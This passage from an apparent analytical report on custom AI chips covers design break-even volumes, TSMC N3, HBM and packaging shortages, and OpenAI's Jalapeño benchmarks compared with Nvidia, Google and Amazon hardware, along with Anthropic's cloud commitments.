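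Delay raises the break-even point because merchant chips keep improving. Suppose the custom chip is a year late and merchant chips become 34% better for their price in that year, matching the usual yearly gain in energy efficiency. The custom chip's relative performance drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and the break-even point doubles to about 85,000 chips. A second year of delay raises it to around 366,000.

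Some chips never reach volume production. If a lab thinks its project has a 50% chance of success, it should expect to need twice the volume to break even, because each successful design also has to cover the cost of a failed one. Shan and colleagues write that Meta's and Microsoft's programmes had yet to succeed, although both companies had been working on chips much longer than OpenAI. They take this as evidence that cost is only part of the problem.

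A design can also improve between versions. OpenAI already had a second version of Jalapeño in the factory in August, with about 25% better performance per watt than the first. If a gain of that size raises $r$ from 0.8 to 1.0 at the same power, each chip saves $18,000 instead of $12,000. Over 80,000 chips, the difference is $480 million, which should easily cover another set of masks.

Software affects both $F$ and $r$. OpenAI's engineers write Jalapeño's kernels, the routines that do the heavy arithmetic, almost as if in machine code, and some are about 3,000 lines long. Each new type of model may need new kernels, so spending on this part of $F$ never quite ends. But the work also raises $r$. Software changes alone more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some settings in less than two weeks.

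A shortage of electricity can reverse the result. In the first illustration, suppose both chips draw 1.25 kilowatts, so a megawatt runs 800 of either. The custom chips cost $14.4 million less per megawatt but do 20% less work. A lab with spare power can make up the difference by adding chips, but a lab without it loses 20% of its output. That loss exceeds the saving once a megawatt of merchant chips earns more than $72 million over its life. At Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, that megawatt costs $50 million to build, so merchant chips are the better choice for a lab short of power if they earn back more than 1.44 times the investment.

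The same reasoning favours a custom chip that does more work per watt, even if it isn't cheap. Jalapeño seems to be one. In the tests that Shan and colleagues describe, it produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin but about the same number per dollar. If that result holds, OpenAI's case for the chip depends more on power than on avoiding Nvidia's margin.

Jalapeño could do better per dollar, because Rubin's results used speculative decoding and Jalapeño's did not. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which Shan and colleagues estimate makes each token three to five times cheaper. However, OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the tests used single prompts with fairly short answers. Jalapeño had no published results for long agentic tasks, which put more strain on the rest of the system.

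### Cheaper design with AI

OpenAI says AI tools shrank Jalapeño's matrix engine by 10% and its vector units by 8%. It also says the AI-assisted blocks were faster and used less power than the first versions, but it didn't give the exact test conditions.

If those parts fill half the die, the die shrinks by about 5%, which saves only about $30 per chip. It makes more sense to fill the freed space with arithmetic units, especially when the die is already at the reticle limit. If that raises performance by 5%, $r$ goes from 0.80 to 0.84 and the break-even point falls from 41,700 to about 37,900 chips.

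The evidence that AI saves time and staff is less direct. Shan and colleagues regard Jalapeño's short timetable as proof that AI speeds up chip design. But they also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team, and Broadcom did much of the physical design. We can't tell from one project how much each of these contributed, and OpenAI has not said how many engineers or months the tools saved.

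The software is better evidence. OpenAI had no kernels for the type of attention DeepSeek's models use until it prepared for the benchmark. Its coding agent, Codex, then wrote efficient, working kernels without help from the kernel engineers. Nvidia's long head start in software has been one of the main reasons to buy its chips, so being able to write kernels with little engineering work may matter more to a new chip's prospects than a smaller matrix engine.

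AI can't lower every part of $F$, because masks, test wafers and licences cost the same however the lab produced the design. If $300 million of the $500 million is engineering and AI halves it, $F$ falls to $350 million and the break-even point to 29,200 chips. Finishing the design sooner helps nearly as much. A chip that arrives six months earlier competes with older merchant chips, so at the 34% yearly rate, $r$ rises from 0.8 to about 0.93. The break-even point then falls to 31,700 chips, even if $F$ stays at $500 million.

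Small buyers gain the most from cheaper design. If the design cost $F$ fell to $100 million, a custom chip would pay for itself after 8,300 units, or about 10 megawatts, an amount that many companies other than frontier labs could use. For a lab that installs a gigawatt, or 800,000 chips, a $500 million design costs $625 per chip. Halving the design cost would increase the lab's net saving by less than 3%, from $9.1 billion to $9.35 billion.

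A large lab might instead use cheaper design to make more kinds of chip. If each design cost $250 million, the lab could design one chip to process prompts and another to generate answers for what a single design costs today. Each would break even at 20,800 units if it performed as well as the general chip. Nvidia can use the same tools, but cheaper design gives it little room to cut prices because its operating expenses total only 8% of revenue.

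## Which part of the supply chain limits output, and does a custom chip help?

In late 2026 a lab can't order as many custom chips as it can pay for, although the break-even calculations in the previous section assume it can. TSMC's 3 nanometre (N3) wafers seem to be the scarcest input, but HBM and packaging are also in short supply. A custom chip can help a lab get a larger share of these inputs or more computing from each wafer, but it doesn't increase the supply of wafers.

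An accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging together, so output depends on whichever runs out first:

$$\text{accelerators} = \min\left(W n,\ \frac{H}{h},\ P m\right)$$

Here $W$ is the number of logic wafers and $n$ the number of accelerators each one supplies. $H$ is the number of HBM stacks available and $h$ the number in each accelerator. $P$ is the number of packaging wafers and $m$ the number of finished packages from each. If HBM runs out first, extra logic wafers only add to the stock of unfinished dies.

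### From packaging to memory to logic

Epoch AI has estimated how much of each input goes to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It starts with the number of chips each company sold, then uses die sizes, yields and memory per chip to work out what went into them. It estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an assumed wafer price and scaling up the result to include other foundries. It measures HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimates of the market. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' figures.

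The estimates also allow for the time it takes to make a chip. Logic for accelerators that shipped in 2025 came from wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025.

Epoch AI gives slightly different shares on two pages. One was published on 8 May 2026. The other, from its data series, is undated but probably older.

| Input | May 2026 page | Undated page, for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | about 11% in 2024 and 2025 | about 12% |
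| HBM | nearly all in late 2025 | over 90% |
| CoWoS | 80 to 85% after TSMC expanded | over 90% |

The CoWoS figures may be consistent. According to the newer page, the four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in early 2025 and 80 to 85% later, so an average near 90% for the year is plausible.

Packaging limited output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC had capacity for 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month of its CoWoS packaging at the end of 2024, and raised this to between 65,000 and 75,000 by the end of 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became the limit, because new chips such as Nvidia's B300 and Google's TPU v7 carry much more of it. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% in late 2025.

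Logic wafers were easier to get than HBM or CoWoS. Epoch AI puts the 2025 supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, so a 12% share is only about 400,000. TSMC's factories were busy, but AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. They couldn't do that for HBM or CoWoS because there were few other buyers to outbid.

### Why N3 ran short

In 2026 the main accelerator families moved to N3 at about the same time. Nvidia is replacing Blackwell with Rubin, which uses N3. Google had started making the TPU v7 on N3 in 2025, and its successors use N3 as well. Amazon's Trainium3 wafers entered production in early 2026. AMD and Meta use N3 too.

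Other server chips also moved to N3. Chiam and colleagues list Nvidia's Vera processor, its NVLink 6 switch, the newest Ethernet switches and the chips that drive optical links. They include these chips in their forecast that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 11%, which covers only accelerators from four companies, as a share of all 3 to 5 nanometre wafers. Chiam and colleagues count every AI-related chip, but only on N3. The jump from 11% to 60% therefore exaggerates how fast AI's use of advanced wafers grew.

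AI's share of TSMC's N3 wafers can't keep rising at this rate. Going from 60% to 86% gives AI 1.4 times as many wafers even if TSMC's output stays the same, but going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%. After 2027, almost all further growth has to come from new factories or newer nodes.

### How many accelerators could phone makers' wafers supply?

Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculated what AI companies could make with some of them.

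| Phone wafers moved to AI | Rubin GPUs | TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (21,850 wafers) | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 25% (109,250 wafers) | 0.7 million | 1.5 million |

The larger example works out to 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer. The smaller one works out to 4.6 Rubins per wafer, but the difference is probably due to rounding, since 21,850 wafers at 6.4 Rubins each would make 0.14 million, which rounds to 0.1 million.

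Die area allows far more. Each Rubin has two dies near the reticle limit, so one wafer should supply about 20 Rubins at the yields used in the first section. The TPU figure is also low, since the same yields would give 20 TPU v7s per wafer even if each needed two dies of that size.

Chiam and colleagues don't explain the difference, but most likely they count all the N3 silicon a Rubin system needs, including its processors and switches. If those chips use as much N3 silicon as the GPUs and only half the GPU dies work, a wafer supplies about seven Rubins.

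Patel's estimate of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, from the section on lithography, supports this reading. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, a gigawatt would power 352,000 Rubins at 2.8 kilowatts each, which is reasonable for a two-die package plus its share of the rack. At 20 per wafer, each would draw only 0.9 kilowatts, less than a single-die Jalapeño plus its share of the rack. Both estimates come from Patel's firm, though, so this shows they are consistent but doesn't independently confirm them.

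At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 5% of the phone wafers would support 0.4 gigawatts of AI computing, and 25% would support 2 gigawatts. Patel expected the US alone to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, so even a severe slump in phone sales would add only a little to the supply of wafers for AI chips.

Such a slump seemed likely in March, because demand from AI had pushed up the price of phone memory. Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone makers would cut their forecasts from slight growth to a fall of more than 10%. But TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips rose by 10% in the third quarter, according to the transcript in 张's report. Revenue can rise while wafer numbers fall, especially as phones move to the more expensive N2, but there is little sign so far that phone makers are giving up much capacity.

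### Why new capacity takes years

TSMC can't install more machines because it has run out of clean-room space. A clean room needs constantly filtered air, a floor that hardly vibrates, and pipes for dozens of gases and chemicals. The company has to build all of this before it can install the machines, and then it has to test each machine and tune the process.

Like Patel, C. C. Wei says that a factory takes two to three years to build. In remarks quoted in Stratechery's January 2026 essay *TSMC Risk*, he said that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. He was aiming at supply for 2028 and 2029.

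Until then, TSMC is trying to increase output from its existing space by converting 5 nanometre lines to N3 and moving some process steps to factories with spare room. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 lines to run at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

TSMC doesn't usually enlarge a node once it has reached its planned capacity, as TrendForce reported in April. It has made an exception for N3. These were its plans on the earnings call of 15 October 2026:

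| New N3 factory | Volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC announced the additional Tainan factory on that call. The Arizona date has moved slightly earlier, but the factory will add few finished accelerators in 2027 because making the wafers and packaging the chips takes several months in total. TSMC also expects to more than double its N2 capacity in 2027.

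TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. It kept that budget in October even as it raised its forecast for sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). For 2027, 张 gives spending forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

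TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Its total capacity has grown by only mid to high single-digit percentages a year, and it will now put most of the growth into advanced nodes. Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large, but he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026).

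TSMC has an interest in describing demand as strong. Asian chip shares were falling on the day of the October call, and 박 presents the company's remarks as a reply to investors' worries. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (2026) reports that a senior TSMC executive gave a similar message on 23 November, at a meeting Taiwan's premier had called to maintain confidence in the economy. But TSMC's actions also indicate a shortage. It is raising prices and building N3 factories it would not normally build, and it would lose a lot of money if it were wrong about demand.

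### Who gets the wafers

When a product is scarce, the seller can raise the price until enough buyers drop out, but TSMC does this only in part. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that customers couldn't survive a fourfold or fivefold price rise and that he didn't want to squeeze them out of the market. TSMC therefore has to decide how many wafers each customer gets.

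AI companies have had priority over phone and PC makers. Chiam and colleagues give several reasons. AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so they bring in more money, and they account for most of TSMC's growth. AI labs have also committed to buying computing power for years ahead, which makes their orders look safer.

AI agents also need many ordinary processors (CPUs) to run their tools, and these are made on the same nodes as accelerators, so the two compete for wafers. Wei said TSMC works with customers to balance wafers among CPUs, GPUs and "XPUs" (custom accelerators). A lab that gets more wafers for its own accelerator may still be held up by a shortage of CPUs.

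TSMC also has to decide how much to trust its customers' forecasts. Wei joked in July that every customer told him the truth, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". Each company plans to grow, often at a rival's expense, so even sincere forecasts can add up to more than the market will buy. Custom chips probably make this worse, because if Nvidia and Broadcom both hope to supply the same OpenAI data centre, both may include it in their forecasts.

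TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand. It talks to the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips, and checks whether their buildings and racks will be ready, so that the chips don't end up in storage. It has also sent teams to the US to inspect data centres and their power supply, and said in October that the results were good. It also looks at the cloud companies' finances. According to 박, TSMC still found more demand than it could supply after allowing for all of this.

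These checks probably favour a lab that can show a finished building with power. They also give TSMC a lot of influence over which AI companies can grow, and the company seems increasingly willing to use that influence. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly in October.

### Did TSMC invest too little?

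Stratechery argues that TSMC caused the shortage by being too cautious. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led cloud companies to spend much more, but TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024 before rising to $41 billion in 2025. Because factories take so long to build, the low spending in 2023 and 2024 limits supply now.

The essay accepts that TSMC's caution was rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are fixed, so an empty factory costs almost as much as a full one. Wei said he was very nervous about spending over $50 billion in a year and that getting it wrong would be a disaster. But the essay argues that this caution moves the risk to the cloud companies, which lose sales when they can't get chips. It concludes that only competition from another foundry would make TSMC invest more.

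The criticism is fair for 2026 but weaker for 2024 and 2025. If packaging and then HBM limited output in those years, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, more N3 factories would have produced few extra accelerators. More packaging lines would have helped, and those were mostly TSMC's responsibility too.

TSMC has raised its spending plans since the essay appeared. In January it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and the midpoint of its current range is 15% higher. Wei gave rising demand as the main reason, but added that equipment had become more expensive, so capacity will grow by less than spending. In June he told reporters that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*), but in January Wei had said that a cloud company already saw TSMC as one.

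### Memory and packaging are still tight

Even with more N3 wafers, the HBM shortage would soon limit output. In May, Epoch AI described all three HBM makers as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

HBM is hard to expand because it uses so much silicon. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and that HBM4 will take nearly four times as much. Rubin also carries 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra will carry about four times as much as Rubin.

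Ordinary memory has also become so profitable that manufacturers have less reason to switch to HBM. Chiam and colleagues think HBM buyers will have to pay more in 2027 to get a larger share of the wafers.

Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in phone and PC sales would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, so the freed wafers would meet only about 20 to 27% of that demand. Their main forecast was a fall of 10 to 15%, which would free about half as much, and they believe memory makers had already planned for it.

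The evidence on packaging is mixed. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the CoWoS shortage was easing. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Demand may have caught up again in those four months. Another reason could be that TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity to match its N3 output, since extra packaging lines would be useless without dies. That leaves little spare capacity if either forecast is wrong. Wei also mentioned a shortage of the machines that test finished chips.

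Companies other than TSMC can do some of the packaging, but there is no such alternative for N3 wafers. Nvidia used Amkor, a packaging specialist, for H200s meant for China. Wei said he welcomed competitors' packaging because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now makes packages five times the reticle limit and is developing ones 9 and 14 times the limit. By area alone, a wafer has room for 16 packages of the current size but only 5 of the largest, and the real numbers are lower because large rectangles fit badly on a circular wafer. TSMC is therefore working on a method called CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of wafers.

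### What a custom chip changes

A lab that buys only Nvidia's chips depends on how Nvidia divides its output among customers. A lab that designs its own chip can also get wafers through its design partner. Google benefited from this because its TPU moved to N3 before Nvidia's and Amazon's accelerators did.

A lab that starts now will find it harder to get wafers. In the lithography section's example, a gigawatt of custom accelerators and the chips around them needed 29,500 N3 wafers. That is less than 7% of what phones were expected to use in 2026, so TSMC could have supplied them without taking any from another AI company. Chiam and colleagues forecast that only 14% of N3 output will be left for everything except AI in 2027. If they are right, most of a new lab's wafers would have to be ones that Nvidia, Google or Amazon wanted for their own chips, so the lab's gain would not be a gain for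 the industry as a whole.

The lab may do better by getting more from each wafer. Jalapeño has one reticle-sized die and a Rubin package has two, so the specifications in the previous section can be compared per die. If yields are equal, a wafer of Jalapeño dies provides 23% less 4-bit arithmetic than a wafer of Rubin dies but 54% more memory bandwidth. OpenAI's design therefore makes better use of scarce N3 wafers for generating answers, where bandwidth matters most.

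But that bandwidth comes from HBM, so Jalapeño presumably needs more memory per logic die. This is a good trade while N3 is the tightest limit, but a bad one if HBM becomes tighter. The designer can change $n$, $h$ and $m$ in the formula at the start of this section, but $W$, $H$ and $P$ depend on the manufacturers.

A custom chip could also use HBM that is too slow for Nvidia. Nvidia has asked for HBM4 that sends about 11 billion bits a second through each connection, and manufacturers have struggled to make enough that reaches this speed. A lab that designs its chip for slower HBM would get somewhat less bandwidth, but it could use stacks that fail Nvidia's test, which would increase the usable supply of HBM without new memory factories.

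A lab can also choose a less crowded node. N2 capacity is growing fastest, but phone makers want it too, and its yields are probably still lower than N3's. The 5 nanometre family is less attractive than it looks because TSMC is converting some of those lines to N3.

A large, firm order might persuade TSMC to build another factory. TSMC decided to build the additional Tainan factory because customer demand was strong, and a lab's order for custom chips adds to that demand. But an equally firm order for Nvidia's chips would do the same. In either case, a factory approved now would produce its first wafers in late 2028 at the earliest.

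## What have the labs designed, ordered or rented so far?

By December 2026, Google and Amazon were using hundreds of thousands of custom chips for frontier models. OpenAI has a chip that does very well in tests, but most of its production is due at the end of 2027. Anthropic rents chips from Google and Amazon and has a small team designing its own. Microsoft and Meta started before OpenAI did, but neither programme had reached large scale by August.

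| Chip | Purpose | Node | Stage | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t and 8i | training (8t), inference (8i) | N3 (N2 according to heise online) | introduced in April 2026 | about 441,000 TPUs of all generations in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | training and inference | N3 | wafers in production since early 2026 | nearly 500,000 of the older Trainium2 in one cluster in 2025 |
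| OpenAI Jalapeño | inference | N3P | first racks due by the end of 2026 | next goal is about 80,000 chips |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | inference | N3 | introduced in January 2026 | unclear |
| Meta MTIA | mostly recommendations | 5 nm, newer chips on N3 | in use | unclear |
| Anthropic's chip | training and inference | undisclosed | early design | none |

### How Jalapeño works

OpenAI designed the chip's architecture and writes the software, Broadcom did the physical layout, and Celestica helped design the racks. Broadcom also makes the switch chips that connect the accelerators, so OpenAI depends on Broadcom for the network as well as the processor.

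Jalapeño's package contains one reticle-sized compute die made on TSMC's N3P process, a small N3E die for external connections, and HBM4 memory. Shan and colleagues estimate that each memory connection carries about 10 billion bits a second. At that rate, an HBM4 stack, which has 2,048 connections, supplies about 2.56 terabytes a second, so Jalapeño needs six stacks to reach its 15.4 terabytes a second. That is 50% more stacks per compute die than Nvidia's Rubin, which has eight stacks for two dies.

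The Jalapeño column below describes the second version of the chip, which was still in the factory in August. A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.

| | Jalapeño | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | about 20 TB/s |
| Power rating | 700 W | 1,800 to 2,300 W |
| 4-bit operations per joule | 19 trillion | 15 to 19 trillion |
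| Memory read per joule | 22 GB | 9 to 11 GB |

Per joule, the two chips do a similar amount of arithmetic, but Jalapeño can read at least twice as much memory, so it needs fewer simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so each byte read allows four operations per token. Jalapeño can do 870 operations in the time it takes to read a byte (13,400 divided by 15.4). It therefore has to process about 220 tokens together to keep its arithmetic units busy, while Rubin needs about 440. The real numbers are different because a chip also has to read the KV cache, the stored data about each conversation so far. Still, Jalapeño should lose less efficiency than Rubin when an operator serves fewer users at higher speed.

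OpenAI also shortened the path between memory and the cores that do the arithmetic. On a GPU, data from any part of the HBM can go to any core, through a shared system of caches and wiring that adds delay and uses energy. Jalapeño divides the cores and the HBM into slices and gives each group of cores fast access to its own slice. A separate network combines the results. This works because programmers know in advance which weights each core will need and can put them in the right slice, but they have to plan the placement carefully for every new model.

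The matrix units are systolic arrays, grids of multiply-and-add units through which numbers move in step. Google's TPUs use them too, but Jalapeño's can handle smaller blocks of a matrix. Suppose a matrix is 300 columns wide. A hypothetical array 256 columns wide would need two passes, with room for 512 columns, so it would use 59% of its capacity. A hypothetical array 64 columns wide would need five passes, with room for 320, and would use 94%. Large arrays can therefore be much slower on a model whose dimensions don't fit them.

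OpenAI chose to run every stage of inference on the same chips. Many operators of Nvidia and AMD hardware split their machines into one group that processes prompts and another that generates answers, since the two jobs need different settings. But the mix of work changes during the day and from one generation of models to the next. If an operator splits 100 equal chips evenly and prompts are 60% of the work, the prompt group limits the whole system to 50/60, or 83%, of what a shared pool could do. The split would then have to make the chips at least 20% more efficient to make up for the lost capacity. Shan and colleagues think splitting can still win where demand is large and steady.

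Jalapeño ran three open-weight models, including two from Chinese labs, in tests by Shan and colleagues, who say many press reports were wrong to describe it as a chip for OpenAI's own models. None of the three was in OpenAI's original production plan. OpenAI says its engineers got them running well in less than two months, with its coding agent Codex doing much of the programming.

A rack holds 128 Jalapeños, and a second rack beside it holds the ordinary servers that control them. Each chip can send 600 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack and another 200 gigabytes a second to chips in other racks. Up to 2,048 chips in 16 racks can work together. Shan and colleagues see the large network as preparation for models with 10 to 20 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, 20 trillion weights take up 10,000 gigabytes, or 78 gigabytes for each chip in one rack, not counting users' KV caches.

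### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI counts nine months from the first circuit code, written around February 2025, to tape-out in November 2025. Shan and colleagues count 16 months to tape-out because they start from the first hiring, around July 2024. OpenAI spent the seven months in between building its team and working out the architecture.

OpenAI's June announcement also described the nine months as "from design to production", which overstates the progress because production comes well after tape-out. By comparison, Google had its first TPU running in its data centres 15 months after starting work on it, but that chip was much simpler and used a 28 nanometre process.

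The published test results came nine months after tape-out. OpenAI had worked with real chips for only three of those months, so the first ones must have arrived around May 2026. Manufacturing, packaging and delivery therefore took about six months.

Production of Jalapeño will increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year. OpenAI is furthest behind Nvidia in volume production, which it will reach more than a year later. Nvidia finished the packaged design of Rubin in October 2025, only a month before OpenAI finished Jalapeño's, and was already shipping Rubin systems to customers by August 2026. Much of Jalapeño's output will have to compete with Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia plans for 2027.

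OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). It will collect reliability data with its data-centre partners until January. The next goal is 100 megawatts, which at 1.25 kilowatts per chip is 80,000 chips in 625 racks. That is about twice the break-even volume in the first example of the section on costs. The compute dies would take about 2,000 wafers, less than 0.2% of the N3 wafers that SemiAnalysis estimates TSMC shipped in 2025. At this scale, OpenAI's own readiness to test, install and run the machines probably matters more than the wafer shortage, but that would change at a gigawatt or more.

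OpenAI has no plans to sell the chip for now and expects to have its "hands full" with its own needs for a long time, according to Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*. A second generation is well advanced, and OpenAI has started planning a third. Because Jalapeño isn't designed for training, the company still needs Nvidia's chips to make new models. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios that Nvidia and AMD would both remain suppliers.

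### The August tests

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures how fast a system serves requests. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. Throughput counts both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. In its charts, OpenAI compares Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, both from the Blackwell generation.

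| Model | Rival | Tokens per second per kilowatt | Advantage | Top speed for one user, in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 against 44,960 | 1.9x | 1,459 against 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 against 11,781 | 1.7x | 700 against 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 against 11,862 | 1.5x | 694 against 182 |

OpenAI also gives some much larger ratios. When each user of DeepSeek R1 gets 169 tokens a second, Jalapeño handles 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300. The GB300 reaches that speed, its maximum, only by serving very few users, so any chip with a clearly higher maximum would have a very large advantage there. The ratios of 1.5 to 1.9 are a better guide to the cost of serving ordinary traffic, and the top speeds are a better guide to products for which customers pay extra to get fast answers.

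TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* accuses OpenAI of cherry-picking, because a comparison per kilowatt hides that the GB300 is the more powerful chip. Multiplying the results by each chip's power rating (700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300) gives the output per chip. On that measure, the GB300 handles 20% more tokens than Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and 30% more on Kimi K2.5, while Jalapeño beats the older GB200 by 11% on GPT-OSS. The GB300's lead is fairly small for a package with two large dies, and Jalapeño handles 1.5 to 1.7 times as many tokens as the GB300 per compute die. A lab that is short of power or wafers has little reason to care about output per package.

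A stronger criticism is that the power ratings leave out the processors, switches and other equipment in the racks. With its share of that equipment included, a Jalapeño needs 1.25 kilowatts, which is 1.8 times its rating. A GB300 rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, or about 1.94 kilowatts each, which is 1.4 times the rating. Measured this way, Jalapeño's advantage over the GB300 falls to about 1.3 times on DeepSeek R1 and 1.2 times on Kimi K2.5. OpenAI measured a sustained draw of at most 550 watts per chip in these tests, so the true advantage may be somewhat larger, depending on how far Nvidia's chips also stay below their ratings.

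Jalapeño's newer node could also explain much of its advantage. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a process in the 5 nanometre family, and moving logic from N5 to N3E allows about 1.43 times as many operations per joule. Jalapeño also has a newer generation of HBM. Both differences weaken OpenAI's results as evidence of a superior architecture, though the much higher top speeds are hard to explain by the node alone.

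Rubin is a fairer comparison because it uses the same process family and the same type of memory. OpenAI published no comparison with it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* pointed out. Shan and colleagues compared the two chips and found that Jalapeño performed better per megawatt and equally well per dollar. For Rubin, they relied on results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July. Both chips were at an early stage, and Nvidia had not yet let SemiAnalysis test Rubin as OpenAI had let it test Jalapeño.

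Speculative decoding complicates this comparison. None of the systems in OpenAI's own charts used it. In the comparison by Shan and colleagues, only Jalapeño's rivals used it, which puts Jalapeño at a disadvantage. But Jalapeño may gain less from the technique than other chips, because checking the drafted tokens uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Jalapeño can do only half as much arithmetic as Rubin for each byte it can read, so it has less idle capacity.

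The short tasks probably work in Jalapeño's favour. An AI agent may go back and forth with its tools for hundreds of steps, and the system has to store the growing KV cache, retrieve it and send each request to the right machine. InferenceX's single prompts test almost none of this. SemiAnalysis has a harder benchmark for agents, called AgentX. Nvidia and AMD have published AgentX results for larger and newer models than the ones OpenAI used, but OpenAI had no AgentX results in August.

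OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and checked that the models were as accurate on a set of maths problems as they are on Nvidia's chips. The chip is therefore unlikely to have gained speed through less accurate arithmetic, but this was not a full independent test. The runs also used the first version of the chip, not the more efficient second one.

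On balance, the tests are good evidence that OpenAI's first chip can compete with the best merchant chips on sale in 2026, which is rare for a first attempt. They show little about how the chip will perform in a data centre with thousands of them, or against the chips Nvidia will be selling when most Jalapeños arrive.

### Google and Amazon

Google's first TPU, from 2015, could only run inference. The second generation added training, and Google has since trained its main models on TPUs, so it already had experience designing chips when demand for language models grew rapidly. The eighth generation again has separate chips for training and inference, whereas OpenAI has chosen one flexible chip. Google can support two designs more easily because it has enough work to keep both kinds of chip busy.

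Google used to keep most of its TPUs for itself and now supplies them to competitors. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. A million TPUs is about seven months of Google's total output at the rate Epoch AI estimates for early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to take several more gigawatts starting in 2027. Supplying outside customers lets Google spread the design cost over more chips, but Google can't use the TPUs it rents to Anthropic for its own Gemini models.

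Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and released an inference chip, Inferentia, before the first Trainium. It doesn't have a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT or Gemini to use its chips in volume, so it relied on an outside lab, Anthropic, for which it opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in October 2025. Despite the name, Trainium chips do both training and inference, and the Trainium3SR that Amazon announced on 1 December is meant to speed up inference.

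Anthropic has committed to Amazon's Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, with an option on later ones, and calls Amazon's cloud business its primary provider for training. It expected large-scale Trainium3 capacity later in 2026. The Trainium4 commitment gives Amazon a buyer before the chip exists. Anthropic's engineers can also tell Amazon what future models will need, which gives Amazon some of the insight into Anthropic's models that OpenAI has into its own.

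### What Anthropic rents, and the chip it is designing

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes its three cloud suppliers minimum payments even if it leaves the capacity unused. Google will get at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. About 84% of this goes to Google and Amazon, whose custom chips Anthropic already uses, but both also rent out Nvidia's GPUs, and the filing's totals don't show how the money splits between chips.

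Renting lets a lab use custom chips without paying for a design or risking a failed one. A lab with three suppliers can also compare them and move work between them if one is late or expensive, but its engineers have to write and tune software for three very different kinds of hardware. The cloud company also adds its own profit to the price, and Google competes directly with Anthropic for customers.

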